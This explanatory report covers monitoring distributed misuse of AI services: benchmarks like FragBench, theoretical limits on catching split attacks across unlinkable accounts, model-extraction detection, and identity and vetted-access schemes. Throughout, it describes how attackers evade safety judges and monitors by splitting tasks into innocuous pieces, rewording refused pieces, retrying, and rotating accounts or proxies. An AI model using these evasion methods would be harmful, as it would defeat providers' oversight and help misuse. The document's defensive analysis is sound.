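Agents leave evidence besides the text of a request. One session may write a file that another opens, or two sessions may connect to the same server. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) represents this evidence as a graph, with a node for each tool call and each result, and links between events that seem related.

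Events can be linked in five ways. Three connect events within one session: a tool call with its result, one step with the next, and any event with an earlier one. The other two can connect events across sessions, by joining those that mention the same file path, web address or machine, or those whose instructions to a tool are nearly identical. The program collects linked events into chains and gives each chain the score of its most suspicious event. Two pieces of an attack with no similarity in meaning can end up in the same chain because both use one file, a connection that neither Clio nor the online monitor is designed to detect.

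Mehta and colleagues built their test from 24 reported cyber campaigns, including GTG-1002, the espionage operation described earlier. In some of these campaigns, the attackers' use of a language model is unconfirmed. The researchers wrote prompts based on each campaign, had Claude split them into 4 to 16 pieces, and generated 100 variants of each campaign with details such as file names and addresses changed. Another model reworded any piece that a safety judge refused. The researchers then ran the pieces in a sealed-off environment to check that together they carried out the attack.

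Seven kinds of detector learned to label events as malicious or harmless. Mehta and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The detectors had overall F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed events and no false alarms. The best were graph neural networks, which classify each event partly by the events linked to it. The safety judge, which evaluates one prompt at a time, did about as well as guessing.

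That comparison favors the detectors. The researchers had reworded the pieces until the judge accepted them, so the judge was bound to do badly. They acknowledge this and describe the judge's result as "near chance on the released corpus by construction". They did not reword the pieces to get past the detectors in the same way.

A more serious doubt is that a detector might partly be learning to tell real records from invented ones. Agents carried out the malicious tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented complete records of harmless work that never took place. Mehta and colleagues tried to match the two kinds of record on features such as chain length and file size. In an early version of the data, every harmless session stood alone, and the two kinds were almost trivially easy to separate. They say that other, unmeasured differences may remain.

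They also split the data by sample and don't report keeping whole campaigns out of the training set, so the detectors may have trained on other variants of the attacks they were tested on. The results may reflect the detectors' ability to recognise a known campaign under new file names more than their ability to find a new one.

The F1 scores for single campaigns are much lower than the overall score. For the best detector, they range from 0.81 down to 0.06. The main reason is that each campaign's few malicious events are scored together with all the harmless events in the test. The published accuracy figures imply that this detector wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless events. Those false flags lower F1 only slightly in the full test, where roughly half of the events seem to have been malicious. For the lowest-scoring campaign, which had only 16 pieces, the F1 of 0.06 means that only about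 3% of flags were correct.

Scoring a chain by its worst event makes this even harder. If each harmless event had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless chain of 20 events would have a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong flag. The real figure may be lower because errors within a chain are probably not independent, but Mehta and colleagues report results only for events, not chains.

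A provider also can't count on the links being there. Mehta and colleagues note that an attacker who keeps changing identifiers can defeat four of the five types of link, so they added the one based on similar instructions. Someone who only asks A, B and C in a chat window leaves no files or tool calls to link.

### A million harmless conversations

The best detector in FragBench did badly on small campaigns because harmless events far outnumbered malicious ones. Every monitor on a large service has this problem. Suppose that a service handles a million harmless conversations during some period, along with ten attack campaigns, and uses the online monitor of Brown and colleagues at the setting that caught 65.8% of campaigns with a false positive rate of 1.47%. The monitor would wrongly refuse something in

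$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0147 = 14{,}700$$

harmless conversations, and it would catch six or seven of the ten campaigns. For each campaign it caught, it would have disturbed more than 2,000 harmless conversations. The standard monitor would disturb just as many and catch five or six campaigns, so looking across accounts would gain the provider about one extra campaign.

This estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would perform. If each campaign used ten conversations, there would be 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a hundred times the largest ratio that Brown and colleagues tested. Clusters would contain more unrelated material, which would make evidence of an attack harder to find.

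Improving recall would help little. Even if the monitor caught all ten campaigns, it would still disturb 1,470 conversations for each one. Cutting this to one wrongly disturbed conversation per campaign caught would require a false positive rate of around 0.0007%, roughly 2,000 times lower than in the test.

The harm from 14,700 wrong refusals would depend on what follows each one. A programmer who only has to rephrase a question loses a minute. If the provider closed the account each time, thousands of people could lose their work because a stranger had asked something similar.

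### Reviewing before acting

A provider can instead treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. A wrong flag then makes some extra work for the provider, and the customer may never know about it. The provider can therefore accept many more false alarms, though not an unlimited number. If people spent five minutes on each of the 14,700 conversations, the work would take 1,225 hours, or a full working day for about 150 people.

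A slower, more capable model could first reread every flagged case. If it kept 90% of the real campaigns and rejected 99% of the false alarms, about 147 false alarms and six real campaigns would remain, so roughly one case in 25 would be real. At an hour per case, investigators would need about 19 working days in total. These rates are invented, and 99% may be too hopeful, because the online monitor has already used a second model to reread its doubtful cases and the remaining false alarms are likely to be the difficult ones.

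Grouping also lets an investigator make one decision about many accounts. If 300 accounts are asking for the same search-engine keywords, the investigator can examine them as one case. Anthropic used Clio this way in the cases above, and a small group of authorised staff reviewed the suspicious clusters. Tamkin and colleagues say that, because of false positives, Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. A cluster of abusive accounts may also contain people who have done nothing wrong.

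An investigator can also check evidence outside the text, such as when the accounts were opened and how their owners paid. Without such evidence, a person reading A, B and C from three accounts would have little advantage over the software.

Review takes time. Brown and colleagues insist on a monitor that works in real time because otherwise "the attack succeeds". This is true of some attacks. Someone who needs three answers can collect them in an afternoon, before any investigator looks. But a lab copying a model through thousands of accounts needs weeks of traffic, so a two-day investigation would still cut off most of it.

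## Can monitoring succeed when accounts cannot be linked?

If an attacker is careful, the text of the requests may be the only evidence that could link the accounts. Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, even a provider with the best possible monitor can stop split attacks only by refusing ordinary users who want the same help, and they calculated how many it must refuse. Real services only partly meet those conditions, which helps explain why some monitors have done much better in tests.

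### Linked accounts and pooled answers

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for instance because they share an account, network address or timing pattern. An access coalition is the party that receives the answers and can pool them. The provider sees linkable groups, but whether an attack succeeds depends on access coalitions.

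When an attacker uses three unconnected accounts, the provider sees three groups instead of one coalition. The provider also sees a single group when a reseller serves a dozen unrelated customers through one account, although each customer is a separate coalition.

Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal defender to make sure that their result did not depend on a weak monitor. This defender has the full record of past requests, knows every link that the provider can make, and has unlimited computing power. It can even know which piece of which harmful task each request would supply. But it doesn't know who will combine the answers, and it has to allow or block each request before the next one arrives. No real monitor with the same kind of information can do better, because the ideal defender could copy the real monitor's decisions.

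### Identical traffic, different outcomes

The proof uses the two worlds described earlier, in which three unlinked accounts ask for A, B and C and belong either to three strangers or to one attacker. The monitor sees the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. (If it makes random choices, the proof assumes they come out the same in both worlds.) The histories are therefore still identical when the second request arrives, so it makes the same decision again, and likewise for the third. If it allows all three, the attacker gets everything needed for the harmful task, while each stranger gets one harmless answer. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in one world but wrongly refuses a stranger in the other, and it can never tell which world it is in.

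More analysis of the same traffic can't help. Classifier scores, embeddings, summaries, the model's draft answers and its internal activations are all computed from the requests, so they are also the same in both worlds. A stronger model might be better at recognising that A, B and C fit together, but the ideal defender already knows that they do and still doesn't know where the answers go.

This argument rules out only certainty, so a provider could still act on probabilities. If three new accounts rarely asked for A, B and C within an hour unless one person controlled them, blocking the third request would be sensible even though it would sometimes be a mistake. Determining how well this can work requires assumptions about how attackers' requests differ from ordinary ones.

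### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues assume the hardest case, which they call role exchangeability. Given everything the provider can see, each request for a particular piece is equally likely to be the attacker's.

Suppose that an attacker needs three pieces of help, A, B and C, and that 10 ordinary users want A, 20 want B and 40 want C. The provider receives 11 requests for A and can't tell which is the attacker's. If it refuses all 11, it stops the attack and wrongly refuses 10 people. If it tosses a coin and refuses all 11 only on heads, it stops the attack half the time and wrongly refuses 5 people on average. Achieving the same protection by blocking B would wrongly refuse 10 people on average, and blocking C would wrongly refuse 20. Dividing the refusals among the pieces would not reduce wrongful refusals, because blocking one piece is enough to stop the attack and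 blocking a second adds no protection.

The general result has the same form. Let $B$ be the number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks on average. For each harmful task, take the piece that the fewest ordinary users want and count their requests, then add these counts over all tasks to get $D$, the number that the provider must block to stop every task. The lowest attack success that any monitor can achieve is

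$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

In the example, $D$ is 10, so blocking 5 requests leaves the attacker a 50% chance. The 70 ordinary users make 70 requests, and full protection requires refusing 14% of those requests. A provider willing to refuse only 1% could block 0.7 requests on average, leaving the attacker a 93% chance.

A provider guarding against several harmful tasks should toss one coin for all of them. An attacker who wants any one of ten such tasks would almost certainly get one if the provider tossed ten separate coins, but has only a 50% chance if it tosses one. Both methods wrongly refuse the same number of requests on average.

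The result depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker follows a fixed plan and asks for each piece once.
- The attacker needs every piece and can't get any of them elsewhere.
- No piece is useful for more than one of the harmful tasks.
- Nothing the provider can see separates the attacker's request from ordinary requests for the same piece.
- The provider knows which piece of each task ordinary users want least.

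Some of these assumptions favour the provider. Attackers can often manage with incomplete answers, as in the biology experiment described earlier, and a real monitor doesn't know in advance which piece will be the least wanted. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of not knowing this by testing a monitor that blocks a request only when it would complete a task. It wrongly refused 22.35% of matched requests, compared with 17.12% for a defender who could see the whole record beforehand. The assumption that tasks share no pieces works against the provider, because refusing a shared piece could disrupt several tasks. When Sun and colleagues let tasks share most of their pieces, full protection required about a quarter fewer refusals.

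### Regular customers make the job easier

The fourth assumption is the most likely to fail, and the provider would benefit if it did. Suppose that all 10 ordinary requests for A came through one company's account, which had been asking for A for months. A request for A from an unknown account would then stand out. The provider could serve the company and refuse the unknown account, though it would have wrongly refused the company once, when the company first appeared.

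Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for the same 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests, varying only the accounts. When every ordinary user arrives through a fresh account, full protection means refusing all 1,998 requests for the least-wanted pieces, or 17.54% of the total. When all the requests for a piece come through one stable group, the provider has to refuse only the first request for one piece of each task, which is 91 requests, or 0.80%.

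Real traffic is somewhere in between, so Sun and colleagues also assigned the ordinary requests to groups at random, in hundreds of different ways, and applied a rule of distrusting new groups. With wrongful refusals limited to 1% of matched requests, the attacker's chance of success was 80% in the median grouping and ranged from about 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of groupings. Some regularity among ordinary users helps, but a provider would need a lot of it to get good protection at that rate of wrongful refusals.

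### What retries change

All of these figures assume that the attacker gets one attempt at each piece. In the favourable case, full protection requires wrongly refusing 0.80% of requests. If the provider may wrongly refuse up to 1%, the attacker's chance of success in that case rises from zero with one attempt at each piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

These two numbers depend heavily on how one counts refusals. Sun and colleagues assume that ordinary users retry as often as the attacker does, and they count every blocked retry against the 1%. If the provider keeps refusing the same 91 users, each of whom tries sixteen times, wrongful refusals rise to about 11% of all requests, although the provider has still turned away only 91 users. To stay within the 1%, it can then use full protection only occasionally. Sun and colleagues also give a version of the formula that counts each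 refused user once, so retries make no difference. A person refused sixteen times is worse off than a person refused once, but hardly sixteen times worse off, and most people would give up sooner.

Retries do more damage to a monitor that is inconsistent. If $r_i$ is the chance that a request for piece $i$ gets through and the attacker may make $R$ independent attempts at each piece, the chance of getting them all is

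$$\prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right].$$

If an attacker needs three pieces and each request has a 50% chance of success, the attacker gets all three 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 91% of the time with five. With more attempts, success becomes practically certain unless the service never releases one of the pieces. If the attacker's requests look like everyone else's, the service can withhold that piece from the attacker only by withholding it from everyone.

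In one favourable setting tested by Sun and colleagues, a simple word-based classifier held attack success to 9% on the first attempt, and a monitor that tallied known pieces held it to zero. With one retry, attack success rose to about 99% against both. The researchers also found that attackers who learn from refusals do much better than those who keep to one approach.

### Testing real monitors on 91 tasks

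The 91 tasks come from an experiment that tested practical monitors as well as the ideal one. Each task is a programming job with an unauthorised purpose, written for the experiment and run only on an isolated machine. Two DeepSeek models refused every task when given it whole, and the attacker's own model, a Qwen model with its refusals removed, could not do any of them alone. The tasks have 365 pieces in total, about four each. Sun and colleagues had language models write harmless-sounding requests for the same pieces, and kept a request only if the resulting program passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's program.

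The researchers then repeatedly chose at random which request for each piece belonged to the attacker. Only the destination of the answer changed, while the text, the order and the accounts stayed the same, so a monitor could not score well just by recognising an attacker's writing style. Every harmless request began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way the models had written them. Without the random assignment, a simple classifier would have separated the harmless requests from the attacker's almost perfectly.

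The evaluation covered eight practical monitors, with settings chosen on separate tasks. Each could refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, which came mainly from real ChatGPT conversations. On the 21 tasks reserved for the main test, attackers succeeded 97.64% of the time against the best monitor that stayed within both limits. Three others reduced the success rate to about 94% but exceeded the 1% limit, and the remaining four stopped no attacks.

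Sun and colleagues also tested the monitors on 23 tasks of unfamiliar kinds. The monitor that had done best earlier refused 65% of matched requests, because settings that suited the earlier tasks did not carry over. The researchers then chose settings using the new tasks themselves, which no provider could do in advance. The lowest attack success rate was still 96% with 1% of matched requests refused, and 60% with 10% refused.

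The refusal limits explain much of this. According to the theory, when everyone uses a fresh account, even the ideal defender has to refuse 2.23% of matched requests to disrupt a quarter of the 91 tasks, so no monitor could have done well with a limit of 1%. Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor given the exact list of which request supplied which piece. It stopped every attack when it kept one tally for the whole service, but it also refused 22% of matched requests. When it kept a separate tally for each linkable group, an attacker with fresh accounts always succeeded.

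The results for the practical monitors are less informative than they look. Four of the eight, including the best one, relied on a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. The typical matched request was over 6,000 characters long and began with background material, so the model failed to reach the question in all but 3 of 2,491 cases. The experiment had also randomly assigned many of these same requests to the attacker. After Sun and colleagues removed the background material, the monitors still could not tell the attackers' original requests from the harmless ones. A strong model reading whole requests might have judged better which pieces belonged to a harmful task, but it could not have told who was asking, because the experiment assigned requests to users at random.

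Drawing lots also builds the theory's main assumption into the data, which is that attackers are indistinguishable from ordinary users. The experiment confirms that the formulas are right when this assumption holds, but can't show how often it does.

### Ordinary users also move in groups

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found a similar limit for a different kind of attack. Khilar, an independent researcher, asked whether a provider that saw only accounts' questions could detect a group of them copying its model. Khilar designed the monitors using about a million messages from real ChatGPT conversations, then tested them once on conversations from 17 later weeks, treating each network address as an account.

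The main obstacle was that harmless users also behave alike. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts finds harmless groups like these every week, so it can raise an alarm only when a group stands out more than they usually do.

Khilar derives a simple bound for the worst case, in which a harmless group sometimes behaves exactly as the attackers would. Let $\pi$ be the share of weeks in which such a group appears and $\alpha$ the share of weeks in which the provider will tolerate a false alarm. Since the monitor reacts to both groups in the same way, its chance of catching the attackers is at most

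$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If the harmless group appears one week in five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 5% of campaigns. A better detector can't raise that limit, as in the two worlds of Sun and colleagues.

Monitoring can work well when the attackers differ from everyone else. In the final test, 50 accounts sent questions from a standard set of mathematics problems, each at an ordinary user's pace. Khilar's monitors, which look for accounts whose subjects shift in the same direction, caught them in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In the earlier design weeks, monitors that checked one account at a time had caught almost none. When the attackers mixed ordinary questions into their traffic, one of the new monitors still caught them in at least half of the weeks. Campaigns that escaped every monitor were also much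 less useful to the attackers, since the small model trained on their answers gained at most 42% as much as one trained on an undisguised campaign. This figure comes from one tiny model and one mathematics test.

Even a small difference can be enough if the campaign lasts. Khilar shows that the best possible test needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{g}$$

weeks to raise an alarm, where $g$ measures how much a week with the campaign differs from a week without it. An attacker who halves the difference doubles the time. That helps only against long campaigns, such as copying a model.

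Khilar's attackers were also far easier to find than real ones would be, because they made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under observation. When their share was 2.5% or less, no monitor both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05%. The monitors also could not tell copying from other coordinated work. A harmless team running a standard mathematics test from a few accounts set off the alarm about as often as the attackers did.

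### Why other monitors did better

The online monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2026 caught about two-thirds of distributed attacks, and TwinGate caught three-quarters. These results seem to contradict the study of unlinkable accounts, which has the same first author as TwinGate, but the tests involved different harmless users and the researchers counted mistakes differently.

| Test | Harmless traffic | Wrongful blocking | What set the attacker apart | Attacks caught |
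|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Coding and web-browsing agents | 1.47% of all harmless conversations | Many sessions working on one target | 65.8% |
| TwinGate (Sun, Li and colleagues) | General questions and harmless tasks | Under 0.2% of all harmless requests | Requests that served a harmful goal | Over 76% |
| Khilar | Real chat users | About 2% of weeks | Many accounts with the same unusual subject | 86 to 100% of weeks |
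| Sun and colleagues | Requests for the same pieces, plus general chat | At most 1% of requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of the rest | Nothing, since lots decided who was the attacker | 2.4% |

Few if any of the harmless agents in the test by Brown and colleagues needed the same help as the attacker, so $D$ in the formula above would be close to zero and stopping the attacks would have almost no downside. Their monitor missed a third of the campaigns because it failed to recognise them, which a better model might fix. The test of TwinGate by Sun, Li and colleagues included harmless tasks split into pieces, but the pieces were not the ones an attacker needs.

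How mistakes are counted matters just as much. On the 23 unfamiliar tasks, the monitor with the exact list stopped every attack but refused about a quarter of matched requests, far over the limit of 1%. In one of the simulations, though, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so the same monitor would wrongly block 0.0155% of all harmless requests. That is less than a tenth of the rate that Sun, Li and colleagues allowed TwinGate.

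Both measures are useful. A provider with ten million requests a day might accept 1,550 wrongful refusals to stop every attack. But those refusals would all fall on the small group with a legitimate need for that particular help, and one in four of their requests would fail. A provider that publishes only the overall rate hides this from them. Any real monitor would also do worse than 0.0155%, because nobody has an exact list of every piece of every harmful task.

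Success also depends on how similar the parts of an attack are. Brown and colleagues write that their monitor "does not solve" distributed misuse, but helps when the parts "leave enough repeated, semantically related evidence". In red-team tests, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer session made little difference after the first few thousand tokens. An attack on one computer system leaves such evidence, but three unrelated questions to a chatbot may not.

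The studies' results on retries also differ. In tests of TwinGate, attackers gained little from retrying, because the system stored each failed request and used it to recognise the next one. In the later study, one retry was often enough to get through. Stored failures help only if the provider can treat them as signs of an attack, but ordinary users' failures go into the same memory if they ask for the same thing and also retry after a refusal.

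TwinGate blocked nothing in the later test when it had to stay within both limits, but this is weak evidence about its design. The adapted version read only the first 64 tokens of requests that were typically longer than 1,300. Even after Sun and colleagues corrected this, the requests were so alike that nearly all of TwinGate's similarity scores were at the maximum. The adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor also blocked nothing, and it used a much weaker model than the original. Neither result shows that the original system would fail on traffic like that in its own test.

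### How closely do real services fit the assumptions?

Providers' published cases suggest that attackers' accounts can usually be linked. Khilar notes, for instance, that Anthropic connected Alibaba's accounts through a fixed prompt that they all used. But attackers whose accounts can't be linked are the least likely to appear in such reports. The customer questions that Moonshot relayed may contain no sign of an attack. If Moonshot's accounts behaved just like those customers, Khilar's bound would apply, and no monitor that reads only the questions could identify the accounts. Khilar did not simulate such a relay, and real ones might be detectable because they mix many people's conversations in one account.

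Ordinary users are probably easier to recognise in practice than in the hardest version of the theory. Many people use one account for months, and a business may send thousands of similar requests through the same account. This is a reason to trust established accounts with sensitive requests. However, that rule would disadvantage new customers, including students and researchers, and a growing service has many new customers. It would also fail against an attacker with stolen access codes, like the hacktivist described earlier.

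The most important number in the theory is how many ordinary people want the least popular piece of a harmful task, and no public data show it. Sun and colleagues kept only tasks for which they could produce at least ten harmless requests per piece, and language models wrote those requests, so their figures don't measure real demand. Some harmful tasks may include a piece that hardly anyone else wants, which the provider could simply refuse. When Sun and colleagues reduced the harmless requests to one for each of the attacker's, one monitor cut attack success on the unfamiliar tasks to 40% on the first attempt, though it rose to 84% with five attempts. A provider could estimate real demand from its own logs by choosing a dangerous task, listing its pieces and counting how many users ask for each.

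The limit of 1% is also a choice. In SecureBio's test, OpenAI's Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, so at least one company already accepts a higher rate where it considers the danger great enough. A provider might reasonably turn away a quarter of the people who ask for some step in making a biological weapon, and send them to a service for verified scientists. Turning away a quarter of programmers to prevent invoice fraud would be much harder to justify. For the worst harms, the formula is better read as an estimate of how many harmless users a provider must refuse for a given level of protection than as proof that defence is impossible.

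The study by Sun and colleagues is about two months old, so critics have had little time to respond. Its central argument is simple enough to check by hand and is unlikely to be wrong. Critics are more likely to dispute how often real attacks meet its conditions.

A provider can also intervene to get evidence that passive monitoring can't supply. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and watching whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the periods are random, a harmless change in traffic is unlikely to match them by chance. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work in response, but it also flagged harmless teams with their own backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time. With twelve weekly periods, the test takes about three months. It can show that some accounts work together, which the text alone may not show,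 but someone still has to find out what they are working on.

Linking even some of the accounts can make monitoring much more effective. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts by looking for others that moved in the same direction. The test favored the monitor, because Khilar also gave it the number of accounts to find and set the alarm threshold using the same weeks used for the test.

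## What ties accounts to the people behind them, and at what cost?

Besides the text of an account's requests, a provider can usually see how the customer paid, which network addresses the requests came from and when they arrived, and it can ask for a passport. This evidence can sometimes show whether A, B and C went to three strangers or to one attacker, which the text alone can't. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something of this kind, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new identity, but they add that strong identity checks limit access and reduce privacy.

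### Payments, addresses and timing

A payment card can link accounts because few people have dozens of cards. The provider can group accounts that share a card, or reject a card it has already seen on a banned account. It can also send a code to a phone number and limit how many accounts each number can open. Either check takes an honest customer a minute or two, but it shuts out people who have no card or don't want to give their number. A determined attacker can get past the card check with stolen cards, as some of the distillers did, and the phone check with rented numbers.

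IP addresses and timing require no effort from customers, since the provider already records them. Anthropic used both against the distillers. But thousands of students may share one university's address, and an attacker can rent a different address for each account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese labs also sent requests through aggregators, go-betweens that automatically obscure details about the user.

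Any one of these signals is weak evidence on a large service. If one in a thousand pairs of unrelated accounts kept the same hours, a million accounts would produce about 500 million false matches. Requiring a match on two more signals, each with the same chance of coincidence, would reduce this to about 500 if all three were independent. They often aren't, because colleagues tend to share an office network, working hours and a company card.

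### A price on each new account

A provider can also restrict what an account may do in its first days or weeks. On Alibaba's busiest day, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests. With a cap of 50 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed nearly 60,000 accounts to send that many. The cap would also annoy an honest new customer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests an hour, and it wouldn't stop someone who needs only A, B and C.

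Raising the price of an account has the same uneven effect. If a usable account cost an attacker $100 (an invented figure), the 20,000 accounts that one proxy network ran would cost $2 million. The four accounts that were nearly always enough for the 50-request project described earlier would cost $400. A spy agency that wants to split one task may therefore be hardly affected by a price that would ruin a reseller.

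### Checking a passport

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which the customer shows a physical government ID to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can look at the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't store the images itself. Anthropic applies the check in only a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

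In April 2025, OpenAI announced an identity check for organisations seeking access to its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the check would tie each developer to a single client organisation and help OpenAI block developers in certain countries. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations, not individual users. If a company of 500 people passes the check, the provider knows which company is responsible for the account but not who typed a particular request.

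Requiring a passport makes it harder for the same person to open a second account only if the provider compares documents across accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. If it does, it can ban the person rather than just the account, and the attacker then has to find someone else willing to show a face and a passport. People do sell that kind of help, so the check makes new identities more expensive, but attackers can still get them.

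### Vetted access for security work

A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its own systems, needs much the same help as a criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic now let testers apply for accounts with fewer refusals. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who supply more evidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

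OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key then protects the account from thieves. Approval for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on some models, but OpenAI's Astra model keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

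Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for people with permission to attack systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Decisions on Red Team Access currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand.

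Higher tiers require evidence that is harder to fake. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar document. An attacker could set up a shell company in a day but would have to wait a year to meet the age requirement, or buy an older company.

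By default, Anthropic also limits approved customers to using their access for their own organisation's security. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval, and for now Anthropic doesn't approve any product that lets clients write prompts. This rule addresses the reseller problem, because if strangers can't send prompts through an approved account, the person using the model is more likely to be the one whose identity Anthropic checked.

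### Vetted access for biology

The biology programmes rely more heavily on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee the access and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. In effect, OpenAI delegates part of the monitoring to the organisation, which knows its staff better than OpenAI does.

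OpenAI also has models made for biologists. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access that organisations can apply for. The Research tier is for frontier work, and the Discovery tier is for everyday tasks such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Institutions must pass a harder review for the Research tier, which gives them more capable help and less strict monitoring. Neither tier lets customers offer the models to outsiders.

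Anthropic has made less progress in biology. Its cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards in place at every tier. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic concedes Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research, and has promised a trusted route for biologists. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

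### What vetting does to A, B and C

Vetted access can reduce the number of honest users a provider must refuse to stop a split attack. In the earlier example, the provider could be sure of stopping the attacker only by refusing all ten ordinary users who wanted A. Suppose that eight of the ten have verified accounts and the attacker doesn't. The provider can then serve those eight and refuse only two honest users.

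The same change helps a provider that accepts only partial protection. If it blocks 0.7 ordinary requests on average, which is 1% of the 70 in the example, the attacker's lowest possible chance of success falls from 93% to

$$1 - \frac{0.7}{2} = 65\%.$$

Vetting helps only if at least one of the pieces looks sensitive enough to restrict. The existing programmes cover requests that resemble hacking or risky biology, so a question about whether fireworks are legal in Arizona would pass unchecked. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't get a verified account. An attacker with one would be better off than before, because the provider would no longer be suspicious of that account's requests for A.

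### After the distillation campaigns

In its February 2026 announcement about distillation, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to spot extraction and tools to find coordinated groups of accounts. It had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. It was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. The announcement included no measure of how well any of this worked.

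The main published measure is Anthropic's later claim of a 90 to 99% cut in harvested data. Besides the problems of interpretation described earlier, this single range covers all the new methods together, so it doesn't show how much the account checks contributed. That would be useful to know, because the stricter verification burdens students and small companies.

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who manipulated exchanges with the company's models to extract their protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. The operators did not break into any database. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, nearly three months before the announcement.

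*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, argues that private defences can't solve the problem. It says that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, although Anthropic's February announcement gives no timeframe. The more important argument is that a lab loses very little when it loses an account, so it will try again as long as the answers are worth more than the accounts.

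The article therefore recommends that the US government punish the labs, starting with limits on what American companies may sell them and ending, if necessary, with full financial sanctions. It also recommends sanctioning the people who run the proxy networks. These penalties could deter a large company that needs American chips or investors, but would do little to deter an anonymous criminal. Labs could also evade them. The article notes that some listed Chinese companies created new subsidiaries within weeks to continue the restricted activity, much as a banned user opens another account.

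### Where identity checks stop working

A reseller can pass an identity check and then let anyone use the account. OpenAI warned Congress about unauthorised resellers in a letter of 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A lab can also pass the check and share its accounts, and NSA, CISA and FBI say some labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one route, some labs' software switched automatically to another. Location checks have a similar weakness. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through rented computers in the United States.

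Stolen credentials are worse for a provider that trusts established customers, because the thief inherits the owner's good record. Anthropic says that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Physical security keys help protect people's logins, but software usually logs in with an API key, which works for anyone who has it. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses it has approved.

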